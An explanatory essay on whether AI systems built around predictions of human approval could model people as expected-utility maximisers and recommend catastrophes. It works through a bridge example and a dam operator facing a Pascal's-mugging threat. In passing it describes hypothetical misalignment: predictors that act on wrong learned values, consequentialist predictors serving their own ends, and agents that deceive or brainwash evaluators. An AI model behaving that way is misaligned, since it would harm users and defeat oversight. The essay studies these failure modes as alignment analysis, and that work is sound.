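# Would an AI that predicts people model them as expected-utility maximisers and so recommend a catastrophe?

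## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

A predictor of people is a learned system that outputs what a given person would do, say or approve of in a described situation. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building AI systems around such a predictor. The system would choose each action by predicting which one its user would favour, and would pursue no long-term goal of its own. They hope such a system would keep following human judgment even once it became very capable.

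The worry is that an AI that predicts people might mistakenly model a person as always taking the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the AI then gets the person's values and beliefs slightly wrong, it might predict that she would approve of something disastrous, and the system would go ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, raised this objection. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose designs it threatened, wrote it down and rejected it.

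Some AI systems already contain a predictor of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learners (systems trained to earn reward) with a mathematical penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive "base policy". These models are still some way from a machine that consults a prediction of one user's judgment before every step.

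### Three designs that act on predictions

In a post on Arbital, a website for technical explanations and discussion, Christiano grouped three kinds of learning system under the name "act-based agents", a term he credited to Yudkowsky. An act-based agent picks each action by predicting the user's approval, instruction or short-term preference about that action.

Suppose Maria has asked an assistant program to arrange dinner for her father's birthday on Saturday. On Thursday the restaurant writes that it has lost her seven o'clock table and can offer half past nine. The program can accept the late table, book somewhere else, or ask Maria.

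An approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of. It predicts how Maria would rate each of the three options if she thought them over, and picks the one with the highest predicted rating. Her father eats early, so it probably books somewhere else.

An imitation learner, as Christiano uses the term, takes the action the user would tell it to take. In Maria's case, it predicts her reply to the restaurant's message. If she tends to answer such messages between meetings with "fine, take it", the program accepts the late table, though on reflection she would have rated that option lower. Other writers, including Cohen and Hutter (2025) in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, use the term for a system that predicts what a person would do herself. For Maria, the two definitions give much the same result.

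A narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer, given what she wants from the current task. The program works out that Maria wants a quiet place at around seven for not much more money, and ranks its options accordingly. It does not try to work out what she wants from life and steer her family towards that. Christiano admitted that the boundary of "narrow" is unclear. A chess player has preferences about the next move, keeping a bishop, winning the game, and the fulfilling life that winning might contribute to, and there is no obvious point at which these preferences stop being narrow.

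He worked out the approval-directed design in most detail. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a machine, Arthur, that estimates how highly a man, Hugh, would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Hugh's ratings are almost always hypothetical, he can oversee many Arthurs at once and still have his time free. Predicting Hugh's ratings instead of asking for them makes the design convenient, but also exposes it to bad predictions.

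The design also limits Arthur's ability. When Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, and Hugh may be wrong. Christiano accepted this limit for all three designs. He wrote that they have only as much foresight as the user, and that "in some sense this is why they are robust".

### Why a rough model of people looked good enough

Christiano used "robust" to mean that act-based agents should still behave acceptably when their model of the user contains a good deal of error. He wrote in the Arbital post that someone with "only the vaguest understanding of humans" could guess that killing the user is not something the user would approve of, do, or want done. A designer would have to get the model of human wants badly wrong, or more likely the underlying framework, to produce a terrible outcome.

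He supported this with a picture in which all the possible interpretations of human preferences form a landscape, with the right one somewhere in it. A system that starts from a wrong interpretation near the right one will still do things like ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulating her, and her answers will correct it over time. The right behaviour is therefore surrounded by a wide crater of behaviours that are good enough, and designers only have to land in the crater. Maria's program may misjudge her taste in restaurants and her father's bedtime, but it will ask her and learn from her answers as long as it has correctly inferred that she would rather hear about a problem than come home to one.

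*Approval directed agents* also argues that the design "fails gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals carelessly, Arthur becomes careless but not hostile, whereas a machine with a wrong goal has a reason to hide the fault from the people who might fix it. Christiano drew the same contrast in discussion with Yudkowsky. He said that predictors will certainly make mistakes about people, but that most mistakes lead only to clumsy service, so anyone who claims a mistake would be catastrophic must explain why it would lead to intelligent optimisation of alien goals.

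The first part of the robustness claim, that people do not want to be killed, is about as safe as a generalisation about people can be. The crater is less secure, because it depends on which wrong models count as near the right one. A model could get Maria's values almost exactly right but treat her as a tireless calculator who acts on them without hesitation. Judged by its values, that model is near the right one, but nothing in it guarantees that she asks, waits or changes her mind. Yudkowsky's objection concerns this sort of model, and understanding the objection requires the calculation that the model attributes to her.

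### Expected utility, and three ways to get it wrong

Expected utility theory, as the *Decision Theory FAQ* puts it, holds that a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the quantity is:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

Here U(*o*) is the value of outcome *o* to the agent, P(*o* if *a*) is the probability that *o* would follow if the agent took action *a*, and the sum is over all outcomes.

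In an example from Christiano, Arthur gives a bridge a 1% chance of collapsing. Suppose, with invented values, that a driver values a safe crossing at 10, a slow but safe detour at 8, and a collapse with the car on the bridge at −1,000. Crossing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −0.1, and the detour has 8, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the detour.

That result depends on the driver's values, prior and counterfactuals, and a predictor needs all three to predict what she will do. Her *values* are the numbers 10, 8 and −1,000. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to a claim before seeing further evidence, in this case the claim that the bridge is unsound. Her *counterfactuals* are the rule by which she works out what would happen if she took each available action, including those she ends up not taking. Counterfactuals are easy to overlook, but the values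 and prior don't determine them. Cohen and Hutter point out that a model used for choosing must predict the outcome of every action under consideration, while we can only observe what followed from the actions someone took.

A mistake in any one of the three can put the driver on the bridge:

| What the predictor gets wrong | Expected utility of crossing | Expected utility of the detour | Predicted choice |
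|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.1 | 8 | Detour |
| Values: collapse counts −100 | 8.9 | 8 | Cross |
| Prior: chance of collapse is 0.1% | 8.99 | 8 | Cross |
| Counterfactuals: crossing never ends in collapse | 10 | 8 | Cross |

To illustrate the last row, suppose the driver reads an inspector's notice every morning and crosses only when the inspector has declared the bridge sound. The bridge has held every time she has crossed. A predictor that estimates what would happen if she crossed from the days when she did cross will predict no danger, even on a morning when the inspector warns her to keep off.

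A *maximiser model* of a person predicts her choices by representing her as taking, at least approximately, the action with the highest expected utility under values, priors and counterfactuals that the model has learned. Expected-utility theory began as an account of what an ideal agent would choose. According to the FAQ, psychologists have repeatedly found that people depart from it in predictable ways, for instance by throwing good money after bad. So a maximiser model uses a standard for choosing well to describe how someone actually chooses.

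Yudkowsky's objection is about how Arthur models Hugh, and it is easy to confuse with a separate problem in the expectation that an approval-directed agent computes. Arthur averages over his own uncertainty about what rating Hugh would give, and Christiano used the bridge to show that this step can go wrong by itself. If Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound, and Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, then crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and Arthur drives across. Christiano proposed that Hugh rate risky behaviour badly and let his ratings reflect how much is at stake. Neither the failure nor the remedy requires Arthur to model Hugh as a maximiser. Yudkowsky's objection could apply even to an imitation learner that averages no ratings.

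The errors in the table would be easy to catch if the driver crossed bridges every day under all conditions, because the predictions would soon fail. The trouble comes in a *new situation*, a case unlike those in the training data, where models that made the same predictions on all the data can make different ones. Yudkowsky (2015) gave Christiano an illustration. A person can look into each of ten barrels, but an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, and the AI predicts "red". The person is appalled by so obvious an error, but "red" was the reasonable prediction for a careful modeller who had only the first nine answers.

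Testing does not easily remove the problem. In another Arbital discussion, about whether machines could learn which plans people would reject, Yudkowsky worried that a small model might seem to have learned a concept perfectly only because its test problems were the same as its training problems. Christiano thought how hard such learning would be was an empirical question, but Yudkowsky feared that the experiment that settled it might come too late.

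### The objection and its provenance

According to Christiano's comment under his own Arbital post, Yudkowsky objected that a predictor of humans would form generalisations such as "the human takes and approves action that maximize expected utility", with the predictor's own version of what utility is and of how counterfactuals work. It might then kill the users, or make some other irreversibly bad decision, because the bad action is what maximises utility under the learned values, decision theory and priors, which are not identical to the human ones. (A decision theory is a rule for choosing, and its treatment of counterfactuals is a large part of what sets one such theory apart from another.)

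Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that a system could identify it as bad if it correctly modelled how people's words relate to their actions. He added that a learner need not get such an extreme case right the first time, provided it can detect its own uncertainty.

Our source for the objection is therefore the man who disagreed with it, and he hedged his account, writing that the complaint "seems to be" this. Yudkowsky's own comments from the same period come close to the objection without setting it out in full. The most useful are in an exchange between the two men at the end of December 2015 about what they called genies, AIs that carry out limited tasks for their users. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes building a genie as perhaps "insanely difficult", compared with "impossibly difficult" for a Sovereign, an AI that decides for itself what is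 good in the long term.

Christiano proposed a thought experiment about a genie that is safe as long as it consults a human. A pseudo-genie consults her only occasionally, and otherwise predicts what she would have said and acts as if she had said it. His weak claim was that the pseudo-genie causes no catastrophe unless it predicts inaccurately or the original genie would have caused one anyway. His strong claim was that, if the human behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be one that seems obviously and badly wrong.

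Yudkowsky granted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong". For example, people would have to behave the same whether or not they remembered the last ninety-nine questions, which in the pseudo-genie's case they never saw. He answered the strong claim with the ten barrels, asking, obvious to whom? He also described how disaster could happen without any glaring error. Suppose a person would give a certain warning about once in a hundred rounds of instructions. Predicting silence is reasonable in any single round, but silence in all hundred could be fatal. If the warnings came independently with a 1% chance each round, a real person would give at least one in about 63% of hundred-round runs. A system that always acted on the most likely response would never receive the warning.

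Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had asked Yudkowsky whether he thought such a pseudo-genie would predict instructions that led to the user's death, and Yudkowsky replied "Yes!" He wanted to keep people involved because he thought they have better settings on what he called reflectively consistent degrees of freedom. These are matters, such as basic values, on which an agent could start from any of several positions and keep that position after further thought. One of his examples was an intuitive reluctance to hand everything over in response to blackmail or to a "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth dominates the expected-utility sum.

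In Christiano's report, as in Yudkowsky's comments, the predictor is wrong about people's values and how they make decisions, and it makes the same fatal prediction. This is decent evidence that Christiano reported the objection fairly. Only his version includes the mechanism, in which the predictor adopts expected-utility maximisation as a general rule about people. Yudkowsky also makes a separate complaint, that a system searching hard for approval might find a proposal that the user really would approve by mistake and that would kill her. In that case the system predicts her approval correctly, whereas the objection in Christiano's report depends on a wrong prediction.

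Yudkowsky's comment on the barrels is dated December 31, 2015, and both men were already using the phrase "act-based" in that exchange. The post and the objection under it probably date from the same few months.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the objection needs five things to be true:

1. The predictor learns a maximiser model of the person.
2. The values, priors or counterfactuals in that model differ from the person's own.
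3. In some new situation, the difference makes a catastrophic action (one that does severe and irreversible harm, such as killing the users) come out with the highest expected utility.
4. Nothing else the predictor has learned about the person corrects the resulting prediction.
5. The system acts on the prediction.

If all five hold, the objection provides the account Christiano had asked for of how a mistake about people leads to the optimisation of alien goals. The maximiser model contains an optimiser. To predict what Maria would do, it searches the available actions for the one that scores best under the values it has assigned to her. If those values are slightly wrong, the search favours the actions whose scores the error inflates most. An ordinary wrong guess about Maria would not be biased towards extreme actions in this way.

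The second premise needs little argument, since no model learned from a finite record will match a person's values and beliefs exactly. The objection depends mostly on the first and fourth, which are in tension. A predictor that generalises well enough to compress human conduct into a single formula has presumably also learned a great deal about what people say when someone proposes to kill them, and the objection requires its predictions to follow the formula instead. The third premise requires that a suitable situation comes up and that the system can take a catastrophic action, which suggests a very capable machine. The fifth depends on engineering, because a program that stops to ask Maria whenever a prediction looks strange could avoid the catastrophe even if the other four premises held.

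A claim similar to the first premise has a separate origin. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct and reject an argument that they trace to a 2019 piece by David Krueger. On their account, it starts from the idea that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner trained on human actions may pick up the simpler one. The danger then comes from too much competence, because the optimal way to achieve almost any X might involve taking control of everything. Yudkowsky's version requires a slightly wrong aim, or a slightly wrong view of the world, and a rule that acts on it whatever the consequences. It doesn't require superhuman thoroughness in pursuing an ordinary aim.

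The general problem remains open. In 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies how safety might work in AI built along the lines of the human brain, revisited approval-directed agents. He dismisses the training methods that Christiano had hoped would produce them but thinks the underlying idea may have merit. He draws on Abram Demski's 2018 explanation of its appeal. An agent that tries to maximise the output of a human evaluation has a motive to deceive or brainwash the human. If the agent instead judges its plans by the human's current standards, a plan to brainwash her scores badly and the agent doesn't pursue it.

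Byrnes argues that no actual human could do the judging, because a capable system would have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, many of them framed in terms that no person could read. A learned substitute would have to judge them instead. He asks how anyone would get that substitute, and what happens when its judgments differ from those of the person it replaces. Yudkowsky's objection describes one such case, in which the substitute has most of the person's values but none of her hesitation. Byrnes does find something similar in ordinary people, who decide against deceiving others because someone they admire would be appalled, even when that person would never find out. He says he does not know whether the same could be built safely into a machine.

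## Why would a predictor treat people as maximisers at all?

Yudkowsky's objection supposes that a predictor would learn in training to model people as expected-utility maximisers, without a designer telling it to, because this is an efficient way to make good predictions. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had an argument for why that might be so. Jessica Taylor, who also worked there, paraphrased it in a written discussion with Christiano and others. She defended it at some length, but said that she was not completely convinced by it and was trying to put it in its strongest form.

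### Predicting a planner by planning

Suppose Maria is about to spend two weeks planning a family holiday, and a predictor has to output the itinerary she will choose. In principle, it could learn the physics of her brain and simulate her planning. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones, and it might predict her this way. Soares thought a practical predictor was unlikely to do this, because simulating a person physically takes far too much computation.

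The predictor can use less computation by working out what Maria wants and planning the trip itself. From her earlier trips, it infers that she likes short flights, dislikes crowds and doesn't want to spend much. It then searches the available flights and hotels for the itinerary that best meets those aims and predicts that she will choose it, which means it models her as a maximiser. If it plans about as well as Maria does, it will often arrive at her itinerary without following her reasoning.

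Soares took this to mean that designers need to understand how such a predictor plans before they can rely on it. People who study how to plan correctly run into unsolved problems in decision theory, and the predictor would have to settle some of the same problems, well or badly. Taylor gave the example of predicting what a person will write in a paper on decision theory. A predictor that does this by planning as the person does may fail if it can't represent the right decision theory among its hypotheses.

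Taylor also described a less philosophical failure, though she did not claim it was the most likely one. A predictor could be very good at planning towards a goal but only mediocre at inferring which goal a person has. It would predict people's plans well in training, but in use it would occasionally output a plan optimised for the wrong goal. Suppose Maria's grandmother is joining the family holiday for the first time. Nothing in the earlier trips shows that Maria cares about stairs, so the predictor leaves stairs out of its estimate of Maria's aims, and its excellent search finds a cheap, quiet house at the top of ninety steps. Its earlier predictions were good because Maria's real aims and the inferred ones led to the same holidays on those trips.

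Taylor concluded that a very accurate predictor would be safe but a somewhat accurate one might not be. She thought a learned system might be safe with a very large amount of computation but dangerous with a realistic amount. Partly accurate predictions are dangerous because their errors are well-made plans for something Maria doesn't want. Soares gave this as one reason why predicting planners is harder than computer vision. Mistaking one object for another does much less damage than planning towards the wrong goal.

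### Could a learned model of thinking do the job instead?

One participant in the discussion doubted that designers have to give a predictor planning abilities. A model far less detailed than a person's whole brain can roughly predict most of what she does, and a neural network might learn such a model from data. On this view, designers don't need to build planning into a system that predicts people who plan, just as they don't need to build weather into a system that predicts weather.

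For much of what Maria does, this seems right. A predictor can learn that she answers messages between meetings with "fine, take it" without considering what she wants from a restaurant. Taylor accepted that shallow pattern recognition might be enough to predict a person who thinks for a minute. She doubted that it would work for a person who thinks for two weeks, because that person must keep deciding what to think about next. Someone working on a long mathematics problem breaks it into parts, and a predictor of her answer may well have to do the same. Unless it has enormous computing power, it can succeed only by choosing helpful parts. A predictor that does this is at least as competent a planner as she is, though its steps may look nothing like hers.

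Christiano set out a similar argument and thought it mostly right. He mentioned a suggested rule of thumb that developers can directly train a system to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. Harder problems require a system that chooses which computations to run based on what they will achieve. Since an intelligent person can work on almost any hard problem, predicting her can be as hard as solving those problems. The argument is therefore that if developers do not build this kind of reasoning into the predictor, training will probably produce it anyway, in a form that nobody understands.

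All this supports the idea that a good predictor of people must be able to plan. That isn't enough to establish the first premise, because a predictor can plan its own calculations without treating the thing it predicts as a planner. Taylor herself suggested that a weather program might choose to simulate the clouds over one important region in detail. It could do so without supposing that the clouds want anything. Her correspondent complained that she had moved from a claim about predicting planners to the broader claim that predicting anything takes some prioritising.

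*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* makes the bolder claim that the best predictor in a very hard domain is itself likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that picks its outputs for their effects. Such a system might predict accurately only while accuracy served its own ends, a possibility that Taylor also raised as an extreme case. That would be a serious danger, but it differs from Yudkowsky's objection, which applies even to a predictor with no ends of its own if its model of the person is wrong.

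Suppose the predictor has modelled Maria as a planner with a bad decision theory. One reply in the discussion was that more data should correct the error. For any model X that uses a bad decision theory, there is a closely related model X′ that uses a better one and predicts people more accurately. Once the learner sees cases where the two models make different predictions, it will use X′.

A simple count shows why this kind of repair might be easy. If predictors can differ from one another in 20 yes-or-no respects, then covering every possibility takes 2²⁰ predictors, or about a million. A learner that starts from one predictor and considers changing one respect at a time has only 20 changes to consider. (If errors separate as neatly as this, a learner can probably find a way to cope with the million as well, as the discussion went on to acknowledge.)

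The reply is convincing for any error that affects everyday predictions, but it assumes that cases revealing the error will turn up before the error matters. Competing decision theories give the same answer for nearly everything people do in a day, including whether to take a detour round an unsound bridge. Their answers differ in odd cases, such as how to respond to a blackmailer who chose you as a victim by predicting your response, and a predictor could watch Maria for years without seeing such a case.

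Another remark in the discussion is that getting the decision theory wrong is "a really mild failure mode". Designers who cannot cope with it have no hope of coping with malign failures, such as a component that deliberately misleads them. At most, the example is a reminder that a system can contain subtle errors that usually stay hidden, and it gives designers little reason to study philosophy in particular.

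This is reasonable advice on where to spend effort, but it does not show that the failure would do little harm. A safeguard against malign components might well miss a predictor that is honest but mistaken. Separately, Christiano thought an act-based agent could get by with a wrong decision theory for a while because it defers to people, who would use better ones in the long run. But the agent defers to its predictions of people, and if those predictions contain the wrong decision theory, it may defer to a judgment that no actual person would give.

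### A goal is a short description

A predictor has limited data as well as limited computation, and a maximiser model can be learned from less data. Suppose Maria's choice of restaurant depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the place is quiet, whether it is near and whether her father is coming. Those facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so a model that lists what she does in each case needs 1,024 entries, and thirty observed bookings would fill in very few of them. A model that gives each fact a weight and predicts she will pick the restaurant with the highest total needs only ten numbers. Thirty bookings might be enough to estimate those roughly, and the same numbers still apply if Maria moves to a city where she knows none of the restaurants.

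Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, compare ways to model people. One way is to train on recordings of what people did, which takes a lot of data from the setting in question and may not carry over to another. Another is to assume that people roughly maximise some reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. Such models can often learn the reward from limited data, and they tend to transfer more easily to new environments. This gives a learner with little data a good reason to try such a model early, though experiments would need to test how well these advantages hold up against data on real choices.

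The advantage depends on the goal being simple. If a modeller may choose the values freely, any behaviour maximises something. As *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out, even a robot that only twitches can be a maximiser in this sense. A model of Maria with a separate value for every action in every situation would just be the list of 1,024 entries again. Laidlaw and Dragan similarly observe that, in their field, a reward model that is too flexible becomes equivalent to imitation and loses its advantages.

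A maximiser model is useful because it gives a person only a few aims. Real people care about many things, most of which rarely affect their choices. A model with ten weights has no room for Maria's views on stairs, and data from thirty ordinary dinners wouldn't lead a learner to add them. The simplicity that makes the objection's first premise plausible therefore also supports the second, since a short list of aims is bound to differ from the person's own values.

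### The noisy maximiser

A model in which Maria always takes the best action would fail the first time she took a worse one. Modellers usually deal with this by letting her make mistakes at random, with costly mistakes being rarer than cheap ones. Laidlaw and Dragan call the result Boltzmann rationality and describe it as the most common way to allow for random lapses. For a single choice, the formula is:

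P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × U(*a*))

Here P(*a*) is the probability that the person takes action *a*, U(*a*) is the action's utility to her (or its expected utility, if the outcome is uncertain), and ∝ means "is proportional to". β is a number, zero or greater, that sets how reliably she picks the better action. The modeller gets the probabilities by dividing the right-hand side for each action by its sum over all the actions.

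Suppose Maria can book a quiet restaurant, worth 3 to her, or a noisy one, worth 1, and β is 1. The two figures are exp(3), about 20.1, and exp(1), about 2.7. She books the quiet restaurant with probability 20.1 / 22.8, or about 88%. Other values of β give other degrees of reliability:

| β | Chance that Maria books the better restaurant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 98% |

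The noise in a maximiser model is no substitute for a person's reluctance to do something terrible. It allows for Maria not taking the top-scoring action, but this makes the model safer only when the scores are close, because the probabilities depend exponentially on the gap between the utilities. If a mistaken model gives a disastrous action a utility of 20 and the best ordinary action a utility of 10, then at β = 1 it predicts the disastrous one with a probability above 99.99%.

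A predictor can also use the same formula to infer people's goals from their choices. Suppose it thinks Maria is equally likely to care most about quiet or about distance. If she cares most about quiet, a quiet restaurant across town is worth 3 to her and a noisy one next door is worth 1. If she cares most about distance, the values are swapped. Maria then books the quiet restaurant. The formula gives that choice a probability of 88% if she cares most about quiet and 12% if she cares most about distance, so the predictor should now be 88% confident that she cares most about quiet. After a second booking of the same kind, it should be 98% confident.

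Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, because it reasons from actions back to the goal that would explain them, instead of from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Some of them think people understand one another in much this way. Yon, Heyes and Press observe in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that we tend to explain everyday behaviour by beliefs and desires. We say that a scientist runs an experiment because she wants data and believes the experiment will produce it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and held that ordinary people could predict one another only by assuming that others are rational agents who pursue their desires in the light of their beliefs.

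If people are fairly good at predicting one another, and do it by inferring goals, then goal-based models of people must be useful for prediction. This partly supports the first premise, although the human case is less like the AI case than it looks. People can also predict one another in other ways. Someone who knows that Maria always orders the fish can predict her order without a theory about what she wants from dinner, and psychologists have built models that predict where a simulated agent will go in a new maze from stored observations of other agents.

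A person who infers someone's goal also uses a human mind to work out how they might pursue it. When she considers how Maria might save money on her father's birthday, she doesn't think of Maria leaving him at home, because she wouldn't do that herself. She doesn't need to have learned that Maria would refuse. A predictor that uses its own planning to predict Maria lacks this help unless its training provides it. Its search can sacrifice anything that its estimate of Maria's goal leaves out. Human success with inverse planning is therefore stronger evidence that an AI would find the method useful than that an AI could use it safely.

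### Mistakes that people repeat

A well-known fault of the noisy maximiser is that it treats people's mistakes as random, when they are not. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A on each of the first four days. The noisy maximiser still predicts with high confidence that she will take route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones, given that she is trying to get to the office.

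Their alternative, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation, so "usually take route A" could be part of one. Before seeing the person act, the model gives each policy π a weight:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

J(π) is the average total reward that policy π would earn, with later rewards counting for less. A policy that serves the person's goal well starts with more weight. As she acts, the model uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of policies that fit what she does and lower the weight of the others. A habit that is slightly bad for her starts out unlikely and becomes likely once she has shown it a few times.

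An example with invented numbers, and without the third route, shows the difference. The noisy maximiser gives route A a 12% chance every day. The rival model has only two policies, "take A nine days in ten" and "take B nine days in ten", with starting weights of 12% and 88%. The walker then takes route A every day.

| Days on route A so far | Noisy maximiser's chance of A tomorrow | Policy model's chance of A tomorrow |
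|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 54% |
| 2 | 12% | 83% |
| 4 | 12% | 90% |

By the fourth day, the walker has done something that had about a one in 5,000 chance under the noisy-maximiser model, but the model's forecast for the fifth day has not changed.

The real calculation is much harder, because the possible policies form a continuous space with many dimensions. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes in the current situation and a list of random numbers, where each list produces a different policy. They train the network to produce policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. In one version, they then simulate thousands of runs with these policies and train a second network to predict the next action from all the actions so far. If the modellers already know what the person is trying to achieve, they can do all of this without recordings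 of people.

They tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The noisy maximiser predicted the players' moves no better than chance, while the policy version did nearly as well as a model trained on other human games. This is evidence against the simplest maximiser model, though the test covered only three kitchen layouts and a goal that the modellers knew in advance.

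Knowing the goal matters here because Taylor's worry was about a predictor that gets the goal wrong. Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if the noisy maximiser cannot explain what people do even when it has the right reward function, nobody can use it to recover the right reward function from what they do. A predictor that treated all mistakes as random, and had to infer the walker's goal from her route, would mistake her habit of taking route A for a liking for the route itself. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that the policy version will be better at inferring rewards, but they left that for later work.

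The policy version is still a goal-based model, since it starts from a reward function and assumes that people are probably close to optimal. But it predicts the walker better because it does not represent her as taking the best available action each morning. A predictor under pressure to be accurate could move further from the maximiser model. It could treat some of a person's actions as habits in the psychologist's sense, which come from past reward and involve no view of what the action will lead to. It could also represent what a person wants using several parts that sometimes conflict, with nothing in the model that corresponds to a utility function.

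The arguments of Soares and Taylor, and the fact that a person's aims describe her behaviour compactly, show why a predictor would tend towards models that contain goals. This tendency is strongest when a person thinks for a long time or when the predictor has little data on similar cases. None of this proves that the predictor will end up modelling people as literal maximisers, and the examples of the commuter and the cooks suggest that it won't for everyday behaviour.

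A mixed model might still treat people as maximisers where it shouldn't. Suppose a predictor has learned both the walker's goals and her habits, and then has to predict what she will do in a situation she has never met. Her preference for route A is irrelevant there, and her other habits may be too. The policy version then falls back on its starting weights, which favour whatever earns the most reward. So even if the predictor had learned not to treat her as a maximiser on her way to work, it could treat her as one again in the new situation, unless it had other evidence about what she would do there.

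## How could a model fit every past choice and still predict a catastrophe?

Suppose Maria is the duty engineer at a dam, and a predictor has the full record of her decisions there, all of which had low stakes. She once spent 50 units, counting money and trouble together, on an inspection that lowered the chance of 10,000 units of flood damage by one in a hundred. The expected gain was 100 units, so a maximiser model predicts that she would pay. She turned down an inspection at the same price that would have lowered the chance by only one in a thousand. The expected gain there was 10 units, and the model gets that choice right too. (All the numbers are invented.)

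While Maria is asleep, the program that operates the gates for her receives a message. The sender claims to run the computer simulation in which Maria and everyone she knows exist. He says he will torture an enormous number of simulated people elsewhere unless the program opens the gates, which would drown the 1,000 people in the valley below. He also says he has already predicted Maria's decision and set the punishment accordingly. The program acts on predictions of her judgment, so it has to predict whether she would open the gates.

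A maximiser model answers by comparing a gain with a cost:

net gain from opening = *p* × *L* − *N* × *v*

*L* is the loss the man threatens, and *p* is how much Maria lowers its probability by opening the gates. *N* is the number of people in the valley, and *v* is the value of each life. Suppose the model puts *L* at 10¹² units, *p* at one in a million and *v* at 100 units. The expected gain is then 1,000,000 units and the cost is 100,000, so the model predicts that Maria would drown the valley.

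Random noise in the model makes no practical difference when one option is ahead by 900,000 units.

### Changing one component at a time

As with the driver at the bridge, changing the prior, the values or the counterfactuals can reverse the prediction.

| What changes | Expected gain | Cost in lives | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Opens the gates |
| Prior: *p* is one in 10⁸ | 10,000 | 100,000 | Keeps them shut |
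| Values: each life counts 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Keeps them shut |
| Counterfactuals: opening has no effect on the threat | 0 | 100,000 | Keeps them shut |

The last row depends on the man's claim that he has already set the punishment. If Maria considers only what her act would cause, the gain from opening the gates is zero, because it cannot change what he has done. The original model instead treats opening the gates as evidence that he foresaw it and spared his victims. Philosophers still disagree about which treatment is right, and Maria may never have considered the question.

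All four versions of the model predict both inspections correctly. Neither inspection put a life at risk, involved odds as long as one in a million, or depended on someone else's prediction of what Maria would do. So the record gives a learner no reason to prefer any version over the others, even though one predicts a massacre.

Smaller changes than those in the table would also flip the prediction. If the rest of the model stays the same, it flips once *p* falls below one in ten million or *v* rises above 1,000 units, so a tenfold error in either is enough. An error that large would be obvious in the price of an inspection, but less obvious in the chance that a stranger controls the universe, because Maria herself may not have a figure in mind that is accurate to within a factor of ten.

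The error has to be in the value of a life in the valley relative to the harm that the man threatens, because multiplying all of Maria's values by 20 would change none of her choices. If the model valued the simulated people at the same rate as the people in the valley, raising the value of a life would raise both sides of the comparison and the gates would still open.

### Could an ordinary record have settled it?

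The example assumes that Maria's record is silent on all three components. How plausible that is varies a good deal between them.

The value of a life is the easiest component to learn. Suppose Maria could once have spent 1 unit on a railing that would lower the chance of a fatal fall by one in a thousand. If she values a life at 100 units, the railing is worth 0.1 to her and she wouldn't buy it, but if she values a life at 2,000 units, it is worth 2 and she would. So if she bought it, she values a life at more than 1,000 units, which is enough for her to keep the gates shut. A predictor that had seen many people's decisions about railings, seat belts and smoke alarms would probably get this component roughly right.

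The prior is harder to infer from past choices. Maria may have deleted a letter that threatened her with a loss of 10⁷ units unless she did something that would have lost her 1 unit. If she had thought the threat had a one-in-a-million chance of being real, complying would have avoided an expected loss of 10 units, so deleting the letter suggests that she put the chance below one in ten million. A probability that low would also be enough to keep the gates shut, but only if the model gives the simulator's message the same probability as the letter, and her past choices don't require it to.

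Counterfactuals are the hardest of all to learn from choices, because competing decision theories seldom disagree about anything that comes up at a dam.

The model can therefore rank a catastrophe highest only if the record lacks certain ordinary choices, or if the new case depends on something that such choices seldom reveal. Someone can present a new case of this kind with very little effort, by writing a hostile or merely eccentric message.

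### Pascal's mugging

The man's message is a version of Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in a 2007 post. In his version, a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, and even 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high.

Yudkowsky was worried about an AI whose prior gives higher probability to claims with shorter descriptions. Such a prior makes the stranger's story improbable, but a few characters in the description can raise the number of victims by far more than they lower the probability. Suppose, crudely, that each character in the description of a threat makes it a hundred times less likely. Writing "10^100" takes six characters, which lowers the probability by a factor of 10¹² but raises the number of victims to 10¹⁰⁰. The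 expected number of victims is still 10⁸⁸, which outweighs everything else in any sum that includes it.

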